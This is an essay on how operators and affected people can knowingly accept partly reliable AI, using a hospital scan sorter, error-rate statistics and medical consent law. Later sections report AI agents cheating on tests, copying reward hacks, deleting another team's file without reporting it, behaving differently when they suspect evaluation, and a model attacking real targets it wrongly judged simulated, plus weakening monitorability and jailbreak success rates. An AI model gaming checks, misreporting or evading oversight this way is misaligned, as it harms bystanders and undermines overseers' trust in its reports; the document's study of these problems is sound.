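# Informed acceptance of partially trusted AI by operators and affected third parties

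## What it means to accept an AI system that is only partly reliable

A partially trusted AI is a system that people use for some tasks although they know it fails at some rate or in some conditions. Many organisations rely on such systems. Informed acceptance is the decision to use one anyway, made by someone who knows what its failures can do. The subject borrows from medical ethics, safety engineering and the philosophy of risk, which dealt with surgery, dams and reactors long before AI. Its main difficulty, which also predates AI, is that the people who decide to run a risk are often not the people it may hurt.

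Waiting for a perfect AI system is rarely possible. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because no organisation can eliminate every failure. Any system will therefore still have some failures, and someone has to decide whether to use it despite them.

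### A hospital and its queue

Suppose a hospital takes 200,000 scans a year and has too few radiologists to read them all promptly, so it buys an AI system that sorts the scans by urgency. Radiologists still read every scan, and the system changes only the order. Sometimes it rates an urgent scan as routine, which delays the reading and the patient's care. If this happened once in every thousand scans, it would affect 200 patients a year.

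The company that built the system is the supplier (the "provider" in EU law). The hospital is the operator (the "deployer"). The radiologist works down the list and will open the late scan. The patient is an affected third party, since she neither supplies nor operates the system. She is also the risk taker, because her body is at stake.

The system also affects other patients, because each scan it moves up the queue delays the scans it passes, whether the alarm is correct or false. The old first-come order delayed urgent patients too, perhaps more of them, and NIST rightly asks for a human baseline against which to compare such systems. But different patients will wait too long under the new order, and a better average does not settle for them whether the system is acceptable.

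The parties also see different risks. A supplier knows how its product performed in its own tests, while the hospital has its own scanners and mix of patients. NIST cautions that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not perceive, and that a system can harm communities that do not use it directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts on AI risk, participants rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks. They rated AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, and the firms that provide computing power, cloud services and data least. The ratings also cover risks far removed from hospital scans, such as the centralisation of power, so they indicate only a general pattern.

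### Residual risk, risk acceptance and informed consent

Suppose the hospital adds safeguards. A radiologist skims the bottom of the list every evening, and no scan may wait longer than three days. Some wrong downgrades will still go unnoticed, and some will do harm within the three days. NIST, following the international standards vocabulary ISO Guide 73, calls this residual risk, defined as "risk remaining after risk treatment". The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to judge this risk acceptable, but *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not fully settle which principles should guide that judgment.

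Accepting a risk means deciding to take on the risk that remains. ISO Guide 73 defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", as quoted in SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association. Other official definitions differ. Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance*, which collects definitions from several countries, includes a Romanian one that describes acceptance as a decision to live with a risk in order to keep certain advantages. It also includes one from the US Department of Homeland Security under which the decision may be "explicit or implicit". Under the US definition, a hospital that never asked for an AI system's error rate could still have accepted the risk by doing nothing about it. Under the ISO definition, the hospital has not accepted the risk, because it did not know what it was taking on. The ISO definition is more useful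 to the hospital, provided that an identifiable person or body makes the decision. Otherwise, nobody can later explain why the hospital went ahead.

Informed consent is narrower than risk acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the phrase as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. To consent is to permit someone else to do something to oneself, so a patient can consent to a biopsy of her own lung but not of anyone else's. Risk acceptance has no such limit. A hospital board can sign off on a risk that will fall entirely on patients, and in ordinary management language it has then "accepted" that risk. The board has made a decision about its own conduct, but it has not consented on anyone's behalf. Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating acceptance with consent.

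### Trust, resignation and ignorance

Trust is easily mistaken for acceptance, and the phrase "partially trusted" adds to the confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. Annette Baier's well-known test distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens on failure. Someone who trusted may have been betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied, as people rely on alarm clocks, is only disappointed. Past some point, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him.

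By these tests a hospital that audits a sample of downgraded scans every month relies on its system without trusting it. That is a perfectly sensible condition to be in. On Richard Holton's account, relying on something requires only that one plan around its happening, which a person can do while harbouring doubts. The patient stands elsewhere. She trusts the hospital, and if its managers knew the error rate and kept quiet, they have betrayed her in a way that software cannot. (Some philosophers reduce trust to a low estimate of risk. On their view most of this contrast disappears.)

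Resignation can look like acceptance from outside, since neither produces complaints. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe people who want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to. They regard this resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Something similar may hold in medicine. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) reports a survey of 22–28 June 2026 in which many US adults thought they had no say over whether their healthcare provider uses AI, and wanted more say. A patient who feels this way may let the hospital use AI to sort her scan without complaining, so her silence is poor evidence that she has accepted it.

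Sources differ on how accepting a risk relates to tolerating it. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that it is properly controlled, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people will take "pretty well as it is". The review *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* defines acceptance as a judgment that exposure is justified enough to live with, permit or support, and toleration as the weaker stance of putting up with it. ISO makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review. A hospital that goes ahead with monthly audits has therefore accepted the risk in ISO's terms and tolerated it in HSE's. The resigned patient has done neither, unless she believes that someone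 competent is controlling the risk.

People cannot make an informed decision to accept an AI system they don't know about, yet writers on AI sometimes count this ignorance as acceptance. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, for example, describes many AI applications as already "accepted subconsciously". Partial awareness is a harder case. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which discusses AI agents that diagnose or triage patients in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that clinics should tell patients about the agent's role even where they may already suspect it, because "incidental awareness is not equivalent to guaranteed disclosure". A patient who guesses that a computer ranked her scan still does not know how often it ranks scans wrongly, or whether she may ask a person to look again.

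### Accepted and acceptable

Even when people genuinely accept a technology, it may still be morally unacceptable. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes the fact that a community accepts "or merely tolerates" a technology from reflection on the moral issues it raises. Surveys can show whether people accept a technology, but they cannot replace the argument needed to judge whether it is morally acceptable.

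One of his cases, taken from Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, shows how much the two can differ. A company planning a plant in Louisiana invited local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they apparently did so. The company never told them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it never presented a quantitative estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities some distance away and passed over those nearest the proposed sites. The plant nominally had local acceptance, but the people who gave it lacked the facts, and some of them were the wrong people to ask. A hospital could make the same mistake by asking a panel of healthy volunteers whether they mind AI sorting scans.

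Better information would not close the gap. Taebi considers shared repositories for nuclear waste, where a host country may agree to take its neighbours' waste because it is poorer or weaker. If willingness were the only test, waste would tend to travel from rich countries to poor ones. Compensation can even out burdens fairly, but it can also become a bribe. Acceptance may also rest on an unfair procedure in which some of those affected had no real chance to take part. Or the burdens may fall so unevenly, or so far away in space or time, that no consultation could reach everyone who bears them.

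A society can be mistaken about which risks are acceptable. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* comes close to defining acceptability as whatever a society agrees on when it derives the tolerable level of risk largely from "a tacit social consensus". Its example is German nuclear power, which parliamentary majorities supported until accidents turned public opinion and politics promptly followed. Critics had already said that the consensus was mistaken. Their claim made sense, whether or not it was right, and it would have made no sense if consensus were what made a risk acceptable.

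People may also refuse a risk that is ethically acceptable. Taebi does not conclude that experts should overrule them. He objects to treating public opposition as an obstacle for marketing to overcome, and he finds most ethical analyses of risk too conceptual because they leave out the views of those exposed. These people have a moral claim to be heard, they hold differing values that a democracy should respect, and they know local facts that analysts miss. He proposes John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium, which involves moving back and forth between judgments about particular cases, middle-level principles and general moral theory, and adjusting each until they cohere. The hospital might test the principle "treat the sickest first" against what patients say about a delayed cancer scan, then revise whichever seems less secure. The method is reasonable, but it has no fixed stopping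 point, and a hospital has to choose by some date.

### Conditions for a knowing acceptance

Put together, these distinctions suggest five conditions that an acceptance should meet before anyone gives it moral weight:

- Someone has stated the risk: how often wrong downgrades happen, to which patients, and how long the delays are.
- The person accepting it understands the statement.
- That person has a real alternative.
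- That person has the authority to accept this risk, for everyone on whom it falls.
- There is a way to withdraw later, or to obtain redress if the harm comes first.

A stated risk can include unknowns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in medicine, people can give informed consent without knowing the side effects if that ignorance results purely from the early stage of the science. The Louisiana company's position was different because it knew what it was building.

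Understanding may not be enough for a free choice. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots with faces, voices and lifelike movement trigger social instincts so strong that even well-informed users may be unable to make a meaningful decision. The argument applies poorly to a scan sorter, which the patient never meets. But it does show that a choice can be informed without being free, which is a reason to list information and freedom separately.

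The demand for a real alternative is the most contested of the five. Some ethicists hold that a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial does not consent voluntarily, because none of his options is decent. Others object that a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with horrible side effects also lacks a decent option, and nobody thinks it wrong to treat her. One reply is that the fault lies in offers that themselves take options away, as a robber's does. This reply fits the hospital case. If no radiologist was ever free to read scans faster, the hospital takes nothing from the patient by offering her the AI queue. If it cut its radiology staff to pay for the system and then asked her to agree, it removed the alternative itself, and her agreement counts for less. Some philosophers reject this reply and think that a lack of decent options weakens voluntariness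 whoever caused it.

Sources differ on who should decide whether a risk is acceptable. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, requires the bodies that approve an operation to accept its residual risk. HSE gave final judgments about tolerability to "the people who have to bear the risks", and said experts owed them the best advice available. Both positions have some merit, since a patient cannot evaluate a sorting algorithm for a whole hospital, but the approving body is not exposed to the risks that patients face.

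The hospital can withdraw its acceptance later by switching the system off, but withdrawal can't help a patient whose tumour grew while her scan waited. Only redress can help her, and she may not know she needs it, because a delay caused by the system looks much like one caused by a busy week.

### Whose acceptance binds whom

Suppose the supplier properly tested the system and judged its residual risk acceptable, and the hospital's board read the results and signed the contract. The radiologist still may not have accepted the system. She may work down the list because her employer requires it, while continuing to object. The supplier's judgment does not commit the hospital either, because a hospital might reasonably refuse a product that another hospital, with different patients, is right to buy.

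The board's signature changes even less for the patient. It shows that the hospital chose to expose her to the risk, which gives the hospital a reason to answer to her and gives her no reason to drop a complaint. One party's acceptance can bind another where some recognised authority connects them, as when legislatures decide for citizens or, in some cases, proxies decide for patients who lack capacity, but a purchase contract does not create that authority.

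The patient also cannot consent for the other people in the queue. If she understands the error rate and agrees to AI sorting, her agreement covers only the effects on her own scan. If she refuses and asks for her old first-come place, keeping a routine scan in an early slot may delay someone else's urgent one. HSE noticed the same problem with dams, which put people nearby at risk for the benefit of others further away. It wrote that once society regulates such a risk, the people who bear it no longer make the judgment themselves, and some end up bearing more of it than others.

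An affected third party who does not accept an AI system does not thereby have a veto over its use. An organ waiting list can be entirely legitimate even if some fully informed, competent patients refuse to wait their turn. A patient can have a strong claim to know how the hospital orders the list, and to redress when the ordering fails her, without having a right to choose her place on it.

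## How to state what is being accepted: error rates, bounds and unknowns

Nobody can knowingly accept a risk that no one has stated, and "the sorter is 90% accurate" does not state one. If a tenth of the hospital's scans are urgent, a program that called every scan routine would be 90% accurate and would downgrade every urgent patient. A usable statement might read like this:

> In March, version 4.2 sorted 3,000 consecutive adult chest scans from this hospital's own scanners and rated none of the 300 urgent ones as routine. With 95% confidence, it wrongly downgrades at most 1 in 1,000 of all adult chest scans from these scanners. A wrong downgrade makes the patient wait up to three days longer for the scan to be read.

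A statement of what is being accepted covers the task, the conditions, the kind of failure, its rate, the confidence in that rate, its severity and who bears the consequences. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. They count unacceptable conduct, such as unauthorised actions, as failure, along with wrong answers. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. If an AI system that sorts hospital scans marks one "unsure" and passes it to a radiologist, that is therefore not an error. However, a system that did this with half the scans would save the hospital little work.

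A count of errors is unhelpful without a denominator. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions on which test cars from four companies left self-driving mode on Californian roads, and the companies ranked differently after accounting for miles driven. "We have had no complaints" is also a count without a denominator, and it is especially unhelpful when harmed patients seldom know they were harmed.

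An error rate doesn't include how severe the errors are or who they harm, so both need separate statements. The hospital also needs a statement about false alarms, which delay other patients.

### What a clean test proves

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true chance that the sorter wrongly downgrades a scan, and suppose its failures are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in n test scans is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would be a piece of luck with a probability of exactly 5%:

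(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a test of 3,000 scans finds no wrong downgrades, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 1,000. At the hospital's volume of 200,000 scans a year, the system could still make an average of up to 200 wrong downgrades a year. A single failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 3,000, or about 320 wrong downgrades a year.

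The limit on the error rate is much higher for small groups. Suppose only 150 of the test scans came from patients who had had lung surgery, which changes how a scan looks. Even if the sorter made no mistakes on those scans, the limit for these patients would be 3/150, or about 2%. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 scans from that group, all sorted correctly.

The 95% means that someone who used this method on many systems would set the limit too low for at most about one in twenty of them. That guarantee no longer holds if the supplier tried ten versions on the same scans and reported the one that got everything right. The method also assumes that someone notices each failure. If the radiologists who checked the test catch only 80% of wrong downgrades, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), and the 200 a year becomes 250.

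### Why the patient, the hospital and the regulator accept different things

A patient cares about her own chance of harm. The limit on that chance is 1 in 1,000 for one scan, or about 2% if she is scanned every three months for five years. Her chance also depends on facts she may not have. Only urgent scans can be wrongly downgraded, and the test contained 300 of them, so the limit for a patient whose scan is urgent is 1%. If 15 of the 150 post-surgical scans were urgent, the limit for an urgent patient in that group is 18%, because 15 scans are very little evidence.

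The hospital is accepting a yearly total of errors. It needs this total to staff the evening check, budget for compensation and compare the sorter with the old first-come order. Even if the true average were 200, chance alone would bring the total to 175 in some years and 225 in others. Sometimes a hospital should refuse a risk that any single patient might accept, because the hospital takes that risk 200,000 times.

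A regulator has to ask which patients the failures affect. Post-surgical patients make up 5% of the test, which corresponds to 10,000 scans a year. A failure rate of 2% among them would produce 200 wrong downgrades, the same total as a rate of 1 in 1,000 across all patients. The clean test fits both rates about equally well. So the hospital's board could accept "at most 200 a year" without knowing whether it had accepted a small risk for all its patients or a large one for a few. The regulator also has to consider every hospital that uses the same product. If a hundred do, one bad version could fail in all of them in the same week.

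### How much testing very low rates need

To be 95% sure that the sorter wrongly downgrades no more than one scan a year on average, the hospital would need 600,000 test scans without a failure, which is three years of its entire workload. In general, showing with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once per period on average requires observing it for three periods without a failure.

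For more modest targets, the hospital can run the sorter silently for a month while radiologists keep to the old order. This exposes nobody to the sorter's mistakes and yields about 16,700 scans. If the hospital found no wrong downgrades that month, the limit would fall to about 36 a year.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. They started from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

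*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for ten thousand machines running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that having several teams write the same program separately doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates takes an equally infeasible amount of testing.

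In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that, for someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, a stretch of failure-free operation implies only about an even chance of getting through another stretch of the same length. After 3,000 clean scans, then, the hospital has roughly a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean and about a 1.5% chance of a clean year. Anyone who expects better must be relying on something besides the test, such as confidence in the supplier's engineering, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims of extremely low failure rates.

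The evidence discussed so far comes from running a system and watching it. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification avoids the sampling problem, but such a proof doesn't help the hospital much because nobody has written a specification of what an urgent scan looks like.

### Measuring AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using other software, and it can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. To measure how repeatable the results were, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two sets, one of customer-service requests and one of general assistant work. They took the share p of successful runs on each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

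A consistency score can distinguish between two hypothetical agents that both succeed 80% of the time. The first always fails the same fifth of its tasks and scores 1. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing any task on each attempt and scores 0.36. An operator can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second agent's failures follow no pattern, and it has only a 33% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row.

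Rabanser and colleagues found that across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Agents stated more realistic confidence and violated fewer constraints, but their consistency barely changed. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, so the finding may not hold for the best current systems.

They measured safety as one minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, and they kept it out of the overall score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine in an average. Operators should likewise ask for the rate of severe failures separately.

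Some failures are hard to count, including cheating, as when an agent satisfies a task's automatic check without doing the work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had put the figure at 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so differences in the auditors' care don't fully explain the gap. Still, an operator who had seen only the 0.3% figure would have been badly misled. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

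An operator might now consult a source such as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, each calculated as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

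An operator could fairly conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these, because the gap is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. Smaller gaps are less certain. The interval around the figure for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be much narrower than it looks.

An operator could not conclude from GPT-6.2 Astra's average cheating rate of 0.8% that the model would cheat on 8 of the operator's next 1,000 tasks, because Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios and they are not a random sample of anyone's work. The average could also hide cheating concentrated in one scenario. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so an operator can check for this and should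 look first at the environment most like its own.

The rate also doesn't cover honest mistakes or measure how bad the cheating was. In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team, which had not chosen the agent, was still using. The agent finished without reporting the deletion. An operator should also know that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private tests to AI developers.

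### What breaks a bound

**Changed conditions** are the most common cause. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts taking referrals from a children's clinic, the 3,000 test scans no longer represent its patients' scans. Agents can be sensitive to smaller changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when a software tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change of model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

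**Correlated failures** are easy to miss because they reduce a test's effective sample size without changing its apparent size. If a fault spoils every scan from an affected scanner, and the 3,000 test scans came from three scanners, then the hospital has run only three trials for that fault. The 95% limit on the share of scanners with the fault is 63%. Clustering also appears in field data. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts of exits from self-driving mode varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once they allowed for that, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement over time from no change.

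Backup systems also help less when their errors are correlated. If a hospital adds a second AI sorter that uses the same underlying model as the first, the two will tend to miss the same scans. If each misses 1 in 1,000, they will tend to share more misses than the one in a million that multiplying their rates gives. Agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, linked agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. In related experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A rate measured on agents working alone is therefore a poor guide to the rate in such a network.

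**Adversaries** break a bound because they look for failures. Gray Swan reports that in its public attack competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 2.8% worked. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, but they averaged more than 130 successes each. The 2.8% therefore describes that group of attackers, and an operator who attracts only the skilled quarter will see a higher rate. The attacker need not be a criminal. A family doctor who notices that the word "haemorrhage" in a referral moves a scan up the queue may start to use it more than is warranted, which makes other doctors' patients wait longer.

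**Suspicion of being tested** is a newer problem that affects general-purpose models rather than a simple image sorter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test.

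In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's awareness that it is being tested from its tendency to behave the same whether or not it is being tested, and notes that only the latter makes test results trustworthy. Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the company gives little idea of how large the effect was or in which direction it went.

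The direction of the effect is uncertain, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had internet access and no cyber safeguards during an AISI test. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The 21% rate does not estimate how the model behaves in ordinary use, but outsiders still bore the harm.

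A cautious operator could count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of test awareness. Suppose a model has passed 3,000 runs without a failure, but only 120 of them (4%) qualify. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even this limit assumes that the 120 runs are typical of real use and that test awareness always leaves a trace in the record of a run.

Monitoring in actual use would be the natural check, but AISI's findings raise doubts about that too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI agent to watch another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

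### When nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. After a clean test on 3,000 representative scans, the hospital faces something close to risk. An operator that deploys a new kind of agent on a company's network is closer to uncertainty, since it may not even be able to list the ways the agent could fail.

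Many decision theorists think the distinction between known and unknown odds is overdrawn. On their view, a reasonable person can always assign a probability to an event, if only by asking which bets she would take, and ought to act on it. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reply in 1961. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many people prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions, and they prefer the same urn when the prize is for black. No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Whether or not these people are being irrational, they care about how solid the odds are, so an operator who tells them "1 in 1,000" without saying it is a guess withholds something that matters to them. Another difficulty, which Littlewood and Strigini found, is that when the evidence is thin, the odds come mostly from people's prior opinions, so two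 honest experts can study the same test and reach very different numbers.

A person can still make an informed decision to accept a risk when there is no reliable figure for it. She can know that the figure is missing and why, what testers tried and left out, and the worst outcome anyone has been able to describe. If experts have offered estimates, she should hear the whole range, not just the middle.

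The operator can also limit the possible damage instead of the error rate. An agent that can spend at most £500 cannot lose more than that, however often it fails, provided the cap works. Someone can give informed acceptance of that limit without knowing how likely a failure is. This approach suits money and files that have backups. It is less useful for a patient, because nobody can cap the possible harm at a small amount.

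Why something is unknown also matters. A young science can excuse gaps in what doctors tell a patient. The hospital has no such excuse if it has never measured the sorter's error rate for post-surgical patients, because it scanned about 10,000 of them in the past year and has the scans in its archive.

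## Informed consent in medicine and its application to AI

A hospital that can state how often its scan-sorting software fails still has to decide whether to tell patients about it and whether to ask their permission to use it. Medicine has the most developed rules on both points. Courts and ethicists developed these rules mainly for surgery, where one doctor proposes one operation to one patient, and some of the rules fit poorly with software that runs in the background for every patient.

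### The elements of consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), still a standard account, divides informed consent into five elements. The patient must be competent to decide. Her doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and she must understand them. Her choice must be voluntary, so nobody may force, threaten or manipulate her into it. And she must actively authorise the procedure, rather than merely not object to it.

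Faden and Beauchamp also noticed that people use "informed consent" in two senses. In the first, a patient authorises something with understanding and free of other people's control. In the second, someone follows the institution's rules for obtaining consent, which usually require a signature. A patient who signs a valid form without understanding it has consented only in the second sense.

Software can help with some elements of informed consent. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, found that conventional interactive tools have the best record of improving patients' comprehension. The evidence on language models is mixed and comes only from simulations and studies of documents. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits made consent material easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions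 of risk lower. Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI cannot establish a patient's capacity, voluntariness or final authorisation.

They also separate three issues that people conflate as "consent for medical AI": whether the patient consents to the treatment, whether AI's role in it matters to her decision, and whether her data is handled lawfully. Disputes about diagnostic tools are mostly about whether AI's role matters. Software that records a consultation also raises the data issue.

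### What doctors have to disclose

Courts have used two main tests for what a doctor must disclose. In *Natanson v Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required only those disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances, which lets the profession set its own standard. *Canterbury v Spence* (1972) based the standard on the patient instead. A surgeon had operated on a nineteen-year-old's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis, which he later estimated at about 1%, and the young man was paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding whether to go ahead. According to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), US states are roughly evenly divided between the two tests, although the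 difference may blur in practice.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test of disclosure in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk also counts as material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it. On that reasoning, a patient who has told her doctor that she distrusts AI may be entitled to an explanation that other patients are not. But her preference does not by itself make care without AI a reasonable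 alternative, because the same court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that which alternatives are reasonable is a matter of professional judgment.

For a patient whose scan is urgent, the upper limit on the chance that the scan sorter would wrongly downgrade it was 1%, about the size of the risk in *Canterbury*. A delay of up to three days is usually less grave than paralysis, but a blood clot in the lung can kill in that time. The main obstacle to applying the test is that Canterbury was deciding whether to have an operation, while the scan patient has already agreed to her scan and nobody is offering her a decision about the queue. Unless she could take her scan to another hospital, it is hard to say what decision the information would be material to.

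### Whether existing law covers AI

Cohen, a Harvard law professor, asked whether American doctors must tell patients that AI helped them reach a treatment recommendation, and concluded that they are generally not liable if they don't. Doctors already draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients without listing them, and most patients would find it odd if they did. If an AI system is another input of that kind, a court is unlikely to require disclosure under either test.

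He then tried to argue the other side. Suppose a doctor chose treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, the fortune-telling toy. A reasonable patient would want to know. An opaque AI system might seem similar, since the doctor cannot explain its answers. Cohen thinks aspirin is a better comparison, because a doctor may have good grounds for believing that a remedy works without being able to explain why. On this view, the case for disclosure is strongest when those grounds are missing.

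AI can also be compared to a substitute surgeon. In *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983), two urologists operated on a patient who had asked for their colleague, who was off duty, and the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the patient's claims. If a doctor adopts an AI recommendation automatically, the software has arguably taken the doctor's place. But the analogy may not cover all medical uses of AI, because Perna's complaint concerned who performed an operation, and some states limit the duty of informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures.

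Cohen also considered conflicts of interest. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing that he planned to derive a cell line from it, and the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose such interests. A hospital that adopts AI to improve care does not create such a conflict, but one that adopts it to cut costs might. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks is also more exposed to liability.

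The sorter falls mostly on the safe side of these lines, because radiologists still read every scan and the hospital bought the system to cope with a shortage. A patient who sued would also have to show that the undisclosed risk came about and that she, or a prudent person in her place, would have acted differently had she known. If the sorter gets most urgent scans read sooner, a prudent person would probably have had the scan anyway.

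Cohen's point about missing grounds implies, though he only touched on it, that telling the patient is a strange remedy when a doctor has no good reason to think a tool works. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that a patient's agreement cannot make it right to use a tool the doctor has credible reason to believe is faulty, because patients cannot assess or fix its defects. In their view, hospitals should first establish that a system is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask whether patients have a choice to make about it. This seems right, and it means the hospital cannot use a consent form to make up for never testing the system on post-surgical patients.

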